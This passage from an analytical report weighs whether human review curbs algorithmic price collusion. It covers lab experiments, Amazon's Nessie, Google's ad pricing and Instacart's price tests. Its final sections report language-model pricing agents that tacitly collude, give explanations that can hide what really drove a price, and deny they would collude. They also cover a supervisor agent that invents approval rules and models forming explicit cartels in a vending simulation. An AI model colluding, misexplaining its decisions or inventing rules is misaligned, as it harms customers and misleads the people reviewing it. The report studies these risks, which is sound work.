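which is impossible, since a probability can't exceed 1. A person facing two such algorithms could earn an average of 100 by undercutting every other round. Here a reviewer who wanted only to maximise the firm's profit would override the high price and help customers in the process. Yet an estimated 48% of participants cooperated anyway, perhaps because the game was harder to understand with three sellers.

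With two people and one algorithm, the price fell to 1.32. To collude, the two people had to coordinate with each other as well as with the algorithm, and they usually failed. But three people without an algorithm learned to collude as they gained experience. Their average price rose from 1.57 in the first game to 2.40 in the third, when it was no longer significantly different from the price in markets with three algorithms.

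The effect of a single algorithm also depends on its strategy. *Human-Algorithm Interaction* (Normann and Sternberg, 2021) tested a version of tit-for-tat, which copies what its rivals did last. One such algorithm among three sellers raised prices significantly, the opposite of Werner's result, although the firm using it earned less than its rivals. Telling participants whether an algorithm was present made no significant difference. A rule requiring only that reviewers be told their rivals use pricing software might therefore achieve little.

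The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) had no list of the stations that adopted it, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software was introduced. Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't. To help isolate the software's effect, the researchers used adoption decisions made at brand headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at any one station.

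A working paper by Assad reports that adopting the software raised margins by 9% at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted it, but rose 28% when both did. Werner's two-seller laboratory markets show the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the laboratory finding resulted only from the game's design.

However, the petrol study measured the effect of software, not of human review. Because the researchers inferred adoption from prices, they could not see whether anyone approved the recommendations. Managers at the stations with higher margins may have approved every price, in which case their approval did not prevent the increase. Otherwise, the study provides little evidence of what approval would have done. The stations that kept prices down were those where either the station or its rival did not use the software.

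### One seller who prices by hand

Economic theory helps explain why one such seller can matter. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) models a market of N sellers in which prices range from 0 to 1 and the cheapest seller gets every customer. At first, every seller uses software that fixes in advance how it will respond to anything its rivals do. These strategies form an equilibrium, meaning no seller could earn noticeably more by changing its strategy while the others kept theirs.

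One seller then switches to pricing by hand. The model assumes the seller learns by trial and error and, over time, does about as well as the best single fixed price would have done against the same rivals. Economists call this a no-regret strategy.

Suppose ten sellers all charge 1, and each earns 0.1 a round. This can last only if undercutting would earn a seller no more than 0.1 a round, so the pricing software must respond to a cut with low prices. A person pricing by hand undercuts anyway, and the software lowers its prices. Prices can't stay high after that, because the person could undercut them, take every customer and earn far more than 0.1 a round.

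The price doesn't necessarily fall to zero. The researchers construct a case in which it remains at about

(1 + ln N) / N

of its original level, and they prove that it can't exceed this by more than a constant factor.

| Number of sellers | Price that can remain after one seller prices by hand |
|---|---|
| 2 | 85% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 20 | 20% |
| 100 | 6% |

The protection is weakest where there are few sellers, which is also where the experiments found the most collusion. More people pricing by hand would strengthen it. With M of them, the price can be at most about M/e^(M−1) of the highest possible price, whatever strategies the other sellers' software uses. That limit is 74% for two people, 20% for four and 9% for five.

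The result for a single person depends on stronger assumptions. The person's firm must have earned no more than the median profit before switching to manual pricing. If the most profitable seller switches, the price can stay close to 1. The software must also keep the strategy it had before the switch. If it adapts to the person, it may no longer carry out its old threats, and the price can stay close to 1 however many sellers there are. A vendor that regularly updates its product could adapt it this way.

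Most importantly, the person in this model sets prices independently. When the hotel managers in the study by Garcia and colleagues changed a price, they usually copied the software's price, so they would not count as pricing by hand. The theory supports having some sellers who don't use the software, but it gives little support to the idea that an approval step at every seller would have the same effect.

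Leisten's *Algorithmic Competition, with Humans* (2024) is closer to ordinary review because it includes managers who oversee the software. According to Collina and colleagues, the software in this model sets its price in response to rivals' prices in a one-off game, without using the history of earlier rounds.

The two-seller game can illustrate why overrides might matter in that setting. Suppose both sellers charge 4, and one seller's software immediately matches any price cut. A rival that cuts to 3 then earns 90 instead of 120, so it keeps its price at 4. Now suppose that with probability q a manager overrides the software and keeps the price at 4. The rival can expect to earn 180q + 90(1 − q) by cutting its price, which is more than 120 only if q is above one third, so less frequent overrides would leave the high price in place. If overrides were more frequent, customers would benefit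 from the manager's refusal to lower the price, because it would tempt the rival to lower its own.

There is also some reason to doubt that simple pricing software colludes reliably. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies software that estimates demand without looking at rivals' prices, like the software in the earlier example of two shops that both settled on €60. Prices reach the competitive level if all the sellers' software keeps experimenting with different prices, but if the experiments fade out too soon, prices can settle anywhere from near the competitive level to near the collusive level. Sellers whose software takes rivals' prices into account earn more, so ignoring rivals is not a dependable way to collude.

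Wu and Zeevi's result suggests another drawback of overrides, though they don't study human review. A manager who rejects price changes that look arbitrary also ends the software's experiments early, which could leave prices too high.

### When the vendor influences the person

In the cases so far, the software proposes a price and a person decides what to do with it. Many online sellers have more control, because they write the rules that their repricing tool follows. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, an experiment by Hillenbrand, Normann and two others, tested whether the tool's design affects the rules people write.

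The researchers analysed data from 966 people, recruited online and matched in 483 fixed pairs. Each person used a dashboard to choose a starting price between 2 and 10, and rules for what to do after winning or losing a sale. Each pair played five games. The rules ran for 50 rounds in each game, and people could change them only between games. In each round, one customer bought from the cheaper seller. Costs were zero, so the competitive price was 2 and the most profitable price for the pair was 10.

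Everyone could build the same set of rules. Only the advice and shortcuts on the dashboard differed.

| What the dashboard offered | Average price |
|---|---|
| Rules only | 3.43 |
| A neutral chatbot | 3.52 |
| A warning about price wars | 4.13 |
| The warning and a chatbot that promoted long-run profit | 4.15 |
| The warning and a menu of three ready-made strategies | 4.26 |
| The warning and a button for one matching strategy | 5.28 |

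A few sentences warning people about price wars raised prices by 20%. The researchers based the wording on marketing texts and blog posts by companies that sell repricing tools, so sellers are likely to see similar advice in practice.

The neutral chatbot, which ran on a language model, had no clear effect, although 74% of the people with access to it messaged it at least once. The chatbot that encouraged stable, profitable prices added nothing to the effect of the written warning. People may have understood the point without a conversation.

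The menu also had no clear effect beyond that of the warning. Its three strategies were to match the rival's price, to undercut it, and to undercut it until the price reached the bottom and then jump back to 10. Two of these involve undercutting, so the menu made both competition and cooperation easier.

The button had by far the largest effect. The dashboard explained that both sellers would earn more if both started at 10 and matched each other, and one click filled in all the settings. About 40% of the rules in this group were matching rules, compared with 8% when people had only the basic dashboard.

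High starting prices account for much of the difference between the groups. For example, two sellers might each keep their price after a win and match their rival after a loss. If both start at 10, they stay at 10 for all 50 rounds. If one starts at 5, the other drops to 5 and both stay there. If both sellers instead undercut their rival by 1 whenever they lose a sale, a price of 10 falls to 2 within a few rounds. Once the researchers accounted for starting prices, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

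The advice could raise prices even when only one of the two sellers had received it. The researchers ran everyone's rules from the first game against the rules of people who had received no advice. The average price was 3.23 when neither seller had received advice. When one had, it was 0.33 higher with the warning and 0.63 higher with the button. These increases are smaller than those in the original pairs, so part of the original increase came from both sellers having received the same advice.

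### Is human control the vendor's way in?

*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms* concludes from this that the vendor's influence reaches prices through human oversight, rather than being blocked by it. The participants had complete control because they wrote every rule themselves, and that control was what allowed the dashboard to influence prices. This challenges the common proposal to use human control as a remedy for harmful pricing software, which assumes that the person will restrain it.

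Vendors have reasons to use that route. A marketplace that takes a commission on each sale earns more when prices are higher. An independent vendor keeps its subscribers longer if they make more money. Neither needs to share confidential data between competitors or set any price itself. The warning also didn't formally favour increases over cuts, so a requirement that software treat both alike, such as the one in the RealPage settlement, would not cover it.

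The advice was also good for the sellers on average, because a pair's joint profit in this game equals the price, so it is hard to say they were misled. A conscientious employee who wanted the firm to do well would have good reason to follow the advice.

Taking people out of control would not reliably lower prices for customers. In the same study, language models also designed the rules, with instructions to maximise their own average profit and no warning about price wars. Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, produced lower prices than people with the basic dashboard, while two models from February 2026, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5, produced higher ones. GLM-5 with its reasoning mode switched on reached the highest average price of any group, human or model. Without the button's help, most models chose matching strategies with high starting prices, which is roughly what the button had suggested to people.

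Mixing different models weakened this result. Across 75 pairs drawn from all the model versions, the average price was 3.55, not significantly different from the average for people without advice. In the 15 pairs where both models used reasoning, the average was 5.20, about the same as for people who had the button. The researchers accept that human control may therefore still keep prices lower than handing the task to a capable model would.

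Whether human control helps customers depends on what would replace it. People without advice set lower prices than pairs of reasoning models, while people advised by a persuasive vendor set prices about as high as the models did. This gives regulators a reason to examine the vendor's advice, defaults and buttons along with its algorithm, but only a weak reason to remove people from pricing decisions.

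### Why the experiments disagree

Access to a collusive tool lowered prices in the override experiment, but the vendor's help raised them in the dashboard experiment. One difference is that participants who could override the algorithm could undercut in every round, and a single cut set off a punishment that they often prolonged. Dashboard users committed to their rules for 50 rounds, so someone who had chosen to match the rival could not undercut partway through.

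The vendor's suggestion in the dashboard experiment was also easier to follow. The collusive algorithm required people to accept a very low price after any disagreement and then trust their rival enough to return to a price of 4. The dashboard advised people to start high and not undercut, and the rule handled everything else. A vendor that wanted higher prices would do better with the simple strategy, even though the complicated one is more effective when software carries it out on both sides.

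On this reading, human control lowers prices when distrust, impatience or a wish to beat the rival keeps people from maximizing the sellers' joint profit. This effect fades when people learn the profitable strategy, when that strategy is simple, or when someone makes it easy to follow. Firms and vendors have good reason to encourage all three. Review by each seller's own staff can therefore disrupt collusion for a time, but it is an unreliable way to keep a market competitive.

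The number of sellers also matters. With three sellers, undercutting can be in a firm's own interest, so a reviewer can help customers without making a mistake. Keeping more competitors in the market may do more for customers than improving each firm's review.

### What laboratory markets leave out

In these games the cheapest seller takes every customer, which makes undercutting more rewarding than it is for most real shops. The gain is smaller in the earlier example of two shops with no costs, where each sells 120 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If both charge €60, each earns €3,600. If one shop undercuts while the other stays at €60, its best price is €45, which earns it €4,050. That is a gain of 12.5%, compared with 50% in the laboratory game.

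Retaliation also costs the undercutter less. Each shop still earns €3,200 at the competitive price of €40, so the undercutter loses €400 in one round of punishment, less than the €450 it gained. If the punishment is permanent, collusion pays when δ is at least 0.53, compared with one third in the laboratory game, where the threatened punishment is harsher. So it isn't obvious whether collusion would be easier or harder to sustain outside the laboratory.

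Real sellers also find it harder to tell what a rival is doing. In the experiments, everyone saw the prices and knew that demand and costs were constant. A real shop that loses customers may not know whether a rival cut its prices or rain kept people at home. This uncertainty can cause needless price wars, but it can also keep a reviewer from noticing a gradual price increase that they would otherwise question.

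The participants had far more time for each decision than most reviewers do. They watched one price and one rival, and they kept part of the profit. An employee with thousands of prices to approve may never notice that a recommendation is collusive, let alone undercut it. The hotel managers, who had little time, may be a better guide to everyday behaviour than participants who overrode the algorithm in up to half of all cases.

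The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Werner worked on the override experiment, the dashboard experiment, and the comparison of people and algorithms. The override experiment also used the algorithm from Werner's earlier study. This makes the results easy to compare, but other teams need to test different algorithms, with professional pricing managers and more than three sellers.

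In all of these experiments, the people in control earned more when the sellers' profits rose. None of the experiments tested a reviewer who was responsible to customers, or who could see costs and margins across the whole market.

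## Changes that one platform or vendor makes for a whole market

A marketplace, an advertising company or a pricing-software vendor can change thousands of prices with one decision. The sellers' own reviewers get involved afterwards, if at all, and each sees only the decision's effect on one business.

Suppose a marketplace raises its fee from 15% to 17% of the sale price. The seller of a €60 item now keeps €49.80 instead of €51. To get back to €51, the seller's software recommends a price of €61.45. The reviewer sees a 2.4% increase with an obvious cause and approves it. The earlier reasoning about supplier invoices implies that increases matching a higher cost deserve lighter review than others. If the marketplace sells 10 million such items a month and sales hold up, buyers pay €14.5 million more a month. A reviewer who refused the increase would only have made the seller absorb the higher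 fee.

A software vendor can do the same by updating its model. If it gave current revenue less weight for every client, as in the Zalando example, each manager would see one plausible recommendation. A vendor can also change the dashboard without changing the model, as the experiment with the matching button showed.

The platform can often measure the total effect because it holds everyone's records. Suppose the price an advertiser pays per click typically varies by about 10% from week to week, and the platform raises all prices by 5%. An advertiser would need about 32 weeks of data from before the change and 32 from after it to be reasonably sure that prices had risen, and by then much else would have changed. If the platform instead raised prices for only 10,000 advertisers and kept another 10,000 at the old prices, it could measure the difference to within about 0.3 percentage points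 in a single week. Vendors usually have less data than the platform because they see only their own clients' records, but they still have far more than any one client.

### Project Nessie

According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Amazon's pricing algorithm Project Nessie raised prices at other shops as well as Amazon's own. The FTC and 17 states and territories sued Amazon in 2023, and two more later joined. Amazon disputes the government's account, which follows.

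Other online shops used software that followed Amazon's prices. According to Entrepreneur's report on the complaint, Amazon tested in 2010 whether competitors were tracking it and deployed the Nessie algorithm in 2014. The passage of the complaint quoted by GeekWire says that Nessie identified products on which it predicted other shops would follow a price increase, raised those prices, and kept them up once the others had followed. A reviewer at one of those other shops would have had little reason to object, because the recommended price matched Amazon's.

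The FTC estimates that Amazon made more than $1 billion in extra profit from Nessie. In April 2018 alone, according to Insurance Journal (2023), Nessie set the prices of more than 8 million items that customers bought for almost $194 million, or about $24 each. The complaint's figures don't include the average increase. If it was 5%, buyers together paid about $9 million extra that month, but each item cost only about $1.15 more, which few people would complain about even if they knew.

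Amazon staff turned the Nessie algorithm on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, according to Fortune (2023). The FTC alleges that they paused it for Prime Day and the Christmas shopping season, when the press and customers were paying more attention, and then ran it more widely afterwards to make up for the pause. On this account, people controlled the algorithm and used that control to avoid being noticed.

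Amazon says it built Nessie to stop its price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low. A spokesman told Search Engine Land that the project ran on a subset of products for a few years, did not work as intended and ended several years ago (*Amazon's 'secret ad pricing scheme' revealed in previously redacted documents*). GeekWire quotes an account in which former employees describe this kind of problem. When Target held a sale, Amazon and other shops matched its price, then kept the low price after the sale because they were still matching one another.

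The two accounts overlap, since an algorithm that lifts prices out of such a trap also raises a price and waits for rivals to follow. They differ on where prices started. According to Courthouse News, the FTC alleges that Amazon was already making a profit on the products concerned, which is hard to reconcile with a tool meant only for unsustainable prices. Margins from before and after each of the eight or more switches would help settle this.

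Some products may have stayed expensive after Amazon paused Nessie, because if price matching can hold prices down after a sale, it can also hold them up after an increase. Amazon last paused the algorithm in 2019. Bartz and Shepardson report that a retail executive, Doug Herrington, asked in January 2022 about using "old friend Nessie" again, and that the FTC argues Amazon could turn it back on at any time. The court has set the trial for February 2027.

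### Google's search advertising prices

The evidence on Google is stronger because a court heard both sides and made findings. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in search text ads, the short written ads shown with search results. Advertisers buy these ads and may pass some of the cost on to their own customers.

Advertisers bid for these ads in an auction, and the price of a click depends on their bids and on settings that Google controls. The judge found that Google had used these "pricing knobs" to raise prices without any meaningful competitive restraint, according to PPC Land. Google raised prices in small steps so that the people watching advertisers' spending, often professionals, would mistake each increase for the ordinary "noise" of an auction.

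Google could test a change on part of its traffic before applying it to everyone, and it knew how price increases affected its revenue. Jerry Dischler, who ran its advertising business, testified that 5% increases had typically raised revenue, as trial slides from the U.S. Department of Justice show. He also accepted that 10% increases were possible on some searches.

The remedy addresses the secrecy but does not restrict the price. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to report periodically to the government and a committee of outside experts on changes to its text-ad auction. For each change, Google must show what it told the public or explain why no public disclosure was needed. The government can challenge a disclosure it finds inadequate. The judge refused the government's requests to make Google give advertisers more detailed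 data and restore an option to bid only on exact search terms.

Google doesn't have to report experiments, but it must disclose any change that results from one. The judgment doesn't limit an experiment's traffic or duration. A year-long test on a fifth of all searches would cost advertisers as much as a full release lasting about ten weeks. The government still has to propose which changes Google must report and how often, and it could close this gap in that proposal.

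That proposal has been slow to arrive. The committee's first three members started work only on 30 March 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026). By early May the government had not proposed the reporting rules, and the two sides had not agreed on how the committee would access Google's source code. In August they were still negotiating legal protection for the committee's staff. At a hearing on 30 October the judge expressed concern about how long the process was taking, as Koenig reported in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (2026).

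The appeals could also end the reporting duty before it has any effect. Both sides have appealed, and the appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). Google wants the whole ruling thrown out, arguing that it won its customers by offering a better product (MacRumors, 2026, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*).

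### Instacart's price tests

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, bought the pricing-software firm Eversight in 2022. From 2023 it let some supermarkets use the software to test prices on its platform. Ten retail partners had access, according to Quartz. The retailers decided whether to run the tests.

These tests randomly showed shoppers different prices for the same item so that a retailer could measure how many sales it lost at the higher price. Shoppers had no way to object because each saw only one price.

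To compare the prices shown to different shoppers, three campaigning organisations (Consumer Reports, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union) recruited 437 people in four cities to fill online baskets with the same items at the same moment. Fortune (2025) reports that nearly three in four items had more than one price, and that some shoppers saw prices up to 23% higher than others did.

The organisations published their results on 9 December 2025 and asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate. Reuters soon reported that the FTC had done so. On 22 December, Instacart ended all item price tests, effective immediately. It conceded that the tests had "missed the mark for some customers" (CFO Dive) but said that some of the coverage contained misconceptions (PYMNTS, *Instacart Halts Algorithmic Price Testing Following Consumer Reports Study*).

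Instacart ended the price tests for every retailer at once, and no retailer's reviewer had to do anything. It did so voluntarily, before any ruling on whether the tests were lawful. Instacart promised that two families buying the same items from the same store at the same time would see the same prices. Under that promise, retailers can still charge different prices at different stores.

It is unclear how much the tests cost shoppers. Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) puts the cost at up to $1,200 a year for a family. Presumably a family would lose that much only if it repeatedly got the higher prices, which is unlikely when a computer assigns them at random. Comparing shoppers shows how much prices varied, but not whether the average price rose.

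### Controls at the platform or vendor

A platform could limit the damage from a bad change by releasing it in stages, keeping a comparison group on the old prices, having a senior person approve it based on its total effect on buyers, notifying those affected, and letting outsiders audit it. The three companies already used some of these measures, though mostly for another purpose.

| Control | Project Nessie (as alleged) | Google | Instacart |
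|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Some products, with pauses | Small steps | Ten retail partners |
| Comparison group | Not known | Experiments on part of the traffic | Shoppers on different prices |
| Approval based on the total effect on buyers | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Notice | None | Ordered by the court, not yet working in May 2026 | No sign that shoppers knew which prices were tests |
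| Outside audit | None before the lawsuit | Ordered by the court, still being set up | The campaigners' study |

Google and Instacart's retailers used tests to learn how customers would respond to a price. Similar tests could protect buyers if someone set a limit in advance on how much a model update may raise prices. For example, a vendor with clients in 40 towns could update its model in four of them and leave four similar towns on the old version. If prices rise by 6% in the first group and by 2% in the second, where only costs have changed, the update accounts for about 4 percentage points. If the vendor had set its limit at 3 points, it would then withdraw the update.

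Measuring the effect of a vendor's update requires comparing different markets, because sellers who don't get the update may still raise their prices when competitors in their market do. Suppose ten shops in a town charge €60, and the vendor updates the software at five of them. Those five raise their prices to €66, and the other five partly follow by raising theirs to €63. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of €3, but the average price in the town has risen by €4.50.

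A pilot can also miss the effect. In German petrol markets with two stations, margins rose only once both stations had the software. A vendor that tried its product at one station in each market would have found no increase and concluded that it was safe to release everywhere. Online shops and search ads serve a whole country, so there may be no separate local markets to compare. A platform could update only some product categories and compare them with the rest, but buyers and rivals may respond differently in each.

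Giving shoppers in the same store different prices at random allows the most precise comparison, but there was an outcry when Instacart did this, because customers found it unfair. Changing prices for a whole store or town gives a rougher answer but treats everyone there alike. The platform could also refund the difference to those who paid more during the test. If 10,000 buyers each paid €2 extra, the refunds would total €20,000, which is little compared with the cost of a mistaken release to millions.

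Notice helps people only if they can act on it. A seller who learns of a fee increase 60 days ahead can move to another marketplace if one exists. Advertisers who learn of a change to Google's auction have few alternatives, but they can at least stop mistaking the increase for random variation in prices, and regulators and journalists can check what was announced. Where two or three platforms compete, public notice also has a drawback, because a platform can announce an increase early and wait to see whether its rivals announce one too before going through with it.

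An outside auditor's access limits what they can find. The Instacart study worked because shoppers saw different prices at the same moment. It would have found nothing if every shopper had paid 5% more, since all 437 baskets would have cost the same. Detecting the increases that the FTC attributes to Nessie, and those that the court found at Google, therefore requires an auditor who can read internal records.

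The committee that supervised Microsoft after its antitrust case succeeded largely because it had such access, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026). The institute expects Google to resist by exploiting unclear procedures and by building things that formally comply but work badly. The evidence from the first months is mixed. Google produced documents on its licensing deals within four days of a request, but a month after the committee asked to interview someone about data security, Google had not named anyone. In a separate case about advertising technology, Judge Leonie Brinkema also considered a monitor necessary, though with less oversight than the government wanted, according to The Business Times' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor* (2026).

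### An approver who gains from higher prices

The remaining control is senior approval, which is the closest to ordinary review. None of the three companies is known to have based this approval on the total effect on buyers. The obvious objection to it is that the platform's approver also wants higher prices.

The objection is largely right. Suppose advertisers spend $100 million a month on a platform where an extra click costs the owner almost nothing. The platform tests a 5% price increase and finds that it loses 2% of clicks. Revenue rises to $102.9 million, so an executive responsible for revenue approves the increase. Advertisers get 2% fewer clicks and pay $4.9 million more for the ones they still buy. An approver who put advertisers first would use the same data to reject the increase.

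The executive would reject the increase only if it lost more than about 4.8% of clicks. Approval is still useful against plain errors. If a bug doubled prices and drove away 60% of clicks, revenue would fall by a fifth, and any executive would want to stop it. Approval also protects buyers who can easily leave. If 8% of clicks went to a rival after the 5% increase, revenue would fall by 3.4% and the executive would refuse. But that protection comes from the rival, and the judge found that Google had no such rival.

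Concern for its reputation can also hold a platform back, even when it has no strong competitor. Instacart, for example, gave up its tests in under two weeks. But price increases hurt a platform's reputation when people notice them, and the most noticeable increases are not always the ones that cost people most. According to the court, Google made its increases small to avoid notice, and according to the FTC, Amazon timed its increases for the same reason.

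An internal approver would help buyers more with a different instruction and someone to answer to. Before each release, the platform could record how much it expects buyers to pay in total, and an outside auditor could later compare that forecast with what they paid. The approver's bonus should not depend on revenue, and the approver would need the power to refuse a profitable change. No company has an obvious reason to set this up unless a regulator or a court requires it. Even the Google judgment requires much less. Under it, the government may challenge how Google discloses a price increase but not the increase itself, so Google could announce a 5% increase, describe it accurately and charge it the next day.

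## Language-model agents that set prices

Zalando's managers choose a number that sets how much current revenue matters, and they can see how each choice would affect prices. A firm that uses a language-model agent gives it a goal in ordinary words, such as "maximise profit in the long run", and the model interprets that goal when it sets the price of a shoe. Nobody can calculate in advance how prices would change if the firm wrote "steady profit" instead.

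A language-model agent that sets prices can also email suppliers, order stock and write to competitors, so it may raise profits through actions that a review threshold for price changes doesn't cover. It can give the reviewer a reason for every price. Reviewers can more easily approve an increase explained as "Supplier costs are up and demand is strong" than a bare figure, but the agent may write that explanation when it raised the price because a rival did.

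*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) names Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu as recent adopters of generative AI for pricing.

### Two agents that could not communicate

Fish and her co-authors gave each of two competing sellers an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, an agent received its costs, both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous round, and then set a price. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and nobody told them that the rival was also a program.

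The researchers ran the experiment at several currency scales. On the largest, shown here in euros, each unit costs the seller €10, and the first seller's sales are

q₁ = 100 × w₁ / (w₁ + w₂ + 1), where w = e^((20 − p)/2.5)

Here w measures how attractive an offer is at price p, and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. If both sellers consider only the current round, they end up charging €14.70 and earning €223 each. Their combined earnings would be highest if both charged €19.20, which would earn them €338 each.

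Suppose both sellers charge €19.20 and one cuts its price to €16.60, the most profitable cut for that round. It earns about €410, a gain of €72. If the rival responds by charging the competitive price for one round and the first seller does the same, each earns €223 in that round, €115 less than if the first seller had left its price alone. The cut therefore pays only if the chance of another round is below about 63%. An agent that avoids price wars is serving its owner well.

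The researchers compared two sets of instructions, running each 21 times. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The profitability version also told the agent that it "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting version suggested risky experiments and reminded the agent that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Prices were above the competitive level with both versions of the instructions. They were much higher with the profitability wording, sometimes above €19.20, and the sellers' profits came close to the maximum. The reminder about undercutting gave the agents no new information, because agents with the profitability wording also agreed, when asked, that a lower price usually sells more. A manager approving the instructions would probably have accepted either version.

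| Agents or benchmark | Average price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | €14.70 | €223 |
| GPT-4, undercutting wording | €16.89 | €286 |
| GPT-4, undercutting wording, told to prefer early profit | €16.85 | €283 |
| GPT-5.2, profitability wording | €17.90 | €272 |
| Highest joint profit | €19.20 | €338 |

The third row shows the results of an obvious remedy, telling agents to prefer early profit. This should weaken collusion, which depends on the threat of lower profits later. Prices barely moved, and the agents' notes were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, led the model to reason about it.

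Most of the GPT-4 data date from December 2023 and January 2024. Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and prices were still about 22% above the competitive level. They used only the profitability wording, so the new runs don't show whether small changes in wording still matter as much. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may behave differently.

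When one seller's agent had the profitability wording and the other's had the undercutting wording, both still charged supra-competitive prices, but the undercutting agent earned more. A firm whose rival uses the profitability wording may therefore do better with the undercutting wording. But sellers don't always write their own instructions. OpenAI lets people publish customised versions of ChatGPT, including some that help with pricing, and competing sellers who picked the same one would give their agents identical instructions without ever contacting each other.

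### What the agent's notes reveal

A reviewer could try to catch this behaviour by reading the agents' plans. Fish and colleagues collected 88,419 sentences from plans written by GPT-4 agents. Only 239 of these, about one in 370, mentioned a price war, and most of those were about avoiding one. Plans averaged between three and four sentences, so a shop that repriced 10,000 products a day would generate about 35,000 sentences daily. A person would need 49 hours to read them at five seconds each.

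To test whether sentences about price wars affected prices, the researchers reset each run to an early round, deleted the agent's notes and inserted a single sentence advising against starting a price war. The agents then set substantially higher prices. Sentences that favoured undercutting lowered prices, and the effect was twice as large for agents with the profitability wording.

The notes influence the price, so they are worth reading, but they may leave out other influences. A person can learn even less by asking the model about itself. In October 2024 the researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller to collude, and it answered that it would not. Sellers who accepted that answer in good faith could still have ended up with the prices in the table.

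A firm can test an agent's explanation much as the researchers did, by rerunning the decision with one fact changed, which it can't do with a human manager. Suppose the agent raises a price from €60 to €64 and gives higher supplier costs as the reason. The firm reruns the decision with the same costs but with the rival's price at €58 instead of €66. If the agent now recommends €59, the rival's price mattered more than the explanation suggested. Models answer somewhat differently each time, so the firm would need to run each version several times.

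### Project Vend: approval for purchases, not for prices

A small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, provides some evidence from real sales. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, talked to customers over the office chat system and changed prices directly in the checkout system. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

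Most of Claudius's pricing mistakes favoured the customer. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without looking up what they cost, and sold them at a loss. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free items. When an employee pointed out that nearly all of its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, it announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but brought them back within days.

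Claudius raised a price in response to high demand only once, when it increased the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95. A rule requiring human review of price increases above 5% would have flagged that 18% rise, which may have been sensible, but none of the loss-making discounts. Only the shop lost money on those discounts, and it would have needed a price floor to prevent them.

The second phase, which Anthropic reported on in December 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could always see what it had paid for an item and had a better web browser for comparing prices. Anthropic also required it to check the price and delivery time of a new product before making an offer. Quoted prices tended to go up, waits got longer, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic counts these procedures among its most effective changes.

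Anthropic still gave Claudius no access to a payment system, so it had to check with a person before buying anything. Anthropic describes no similar check for price changes. Requiring a check only for purchases is reasonable for a small shop, because a purchase spends the owner's money at once, while a price can be corrected before the next sale. But it would protect customers poorly at a large retailer. The mistaken €2.40 increase described earlier would cost the firm nothing, so no one would be alerted to it under a rule that covered only purchases.

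"Consequential action" is therefore too vague as a trigger for approval. A firm that deploys an agent should list price changes among the actions that need approval, as well as limiting what the agent may spend.

### A supervisor with the same blind spots

In the second phase, Anthropic also gave Claudius a supervisor, another Claude agent called Seymour Cash. In one message, Cash told Claudius that "all financial decisions require CEO approval" and that every price needed a margin of at least 50%, so an item that cost $2 had to sell for at least $4. The message set no upper limit, so the margin rule guarded only against underpricing.

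After Cash's arrival, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved roughly 89% of them overall, which could mean that the requests were good. However, it also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the whole sale. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money in spite of Cash, its chief executive.

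The company attributes much of this to Cash and Claudius running on the same underlying model. Both were too willing to please. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Cash approved the idea enthusiastically. Neither agent noticed the legal problem, so the second review added nothing. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures.

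*The Wall Street Journal* tested a similar pair of agents in its newsroom. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the shop ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The reporters were trying to trick the agents, so ordinary customers would probably have done less damage, but an online seller may also have customers who try to trick its agents.

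### Agents that could email their rivals

Project Vend's agents had no competing shop to collude with. Andon Labs, the AI safety company that helped Anthropic run the project, also tests models in a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*, where a model runs a vending machine for a year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another, which makes explicit price-fixing possible.

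| Results published in 2026 | Model | Price coordination in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Coordinated prices with rivals; bottled water rose to $3 |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | Started every cartel in five games |
| September | Claude Opus 5 (earlier runs) | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None in four games |

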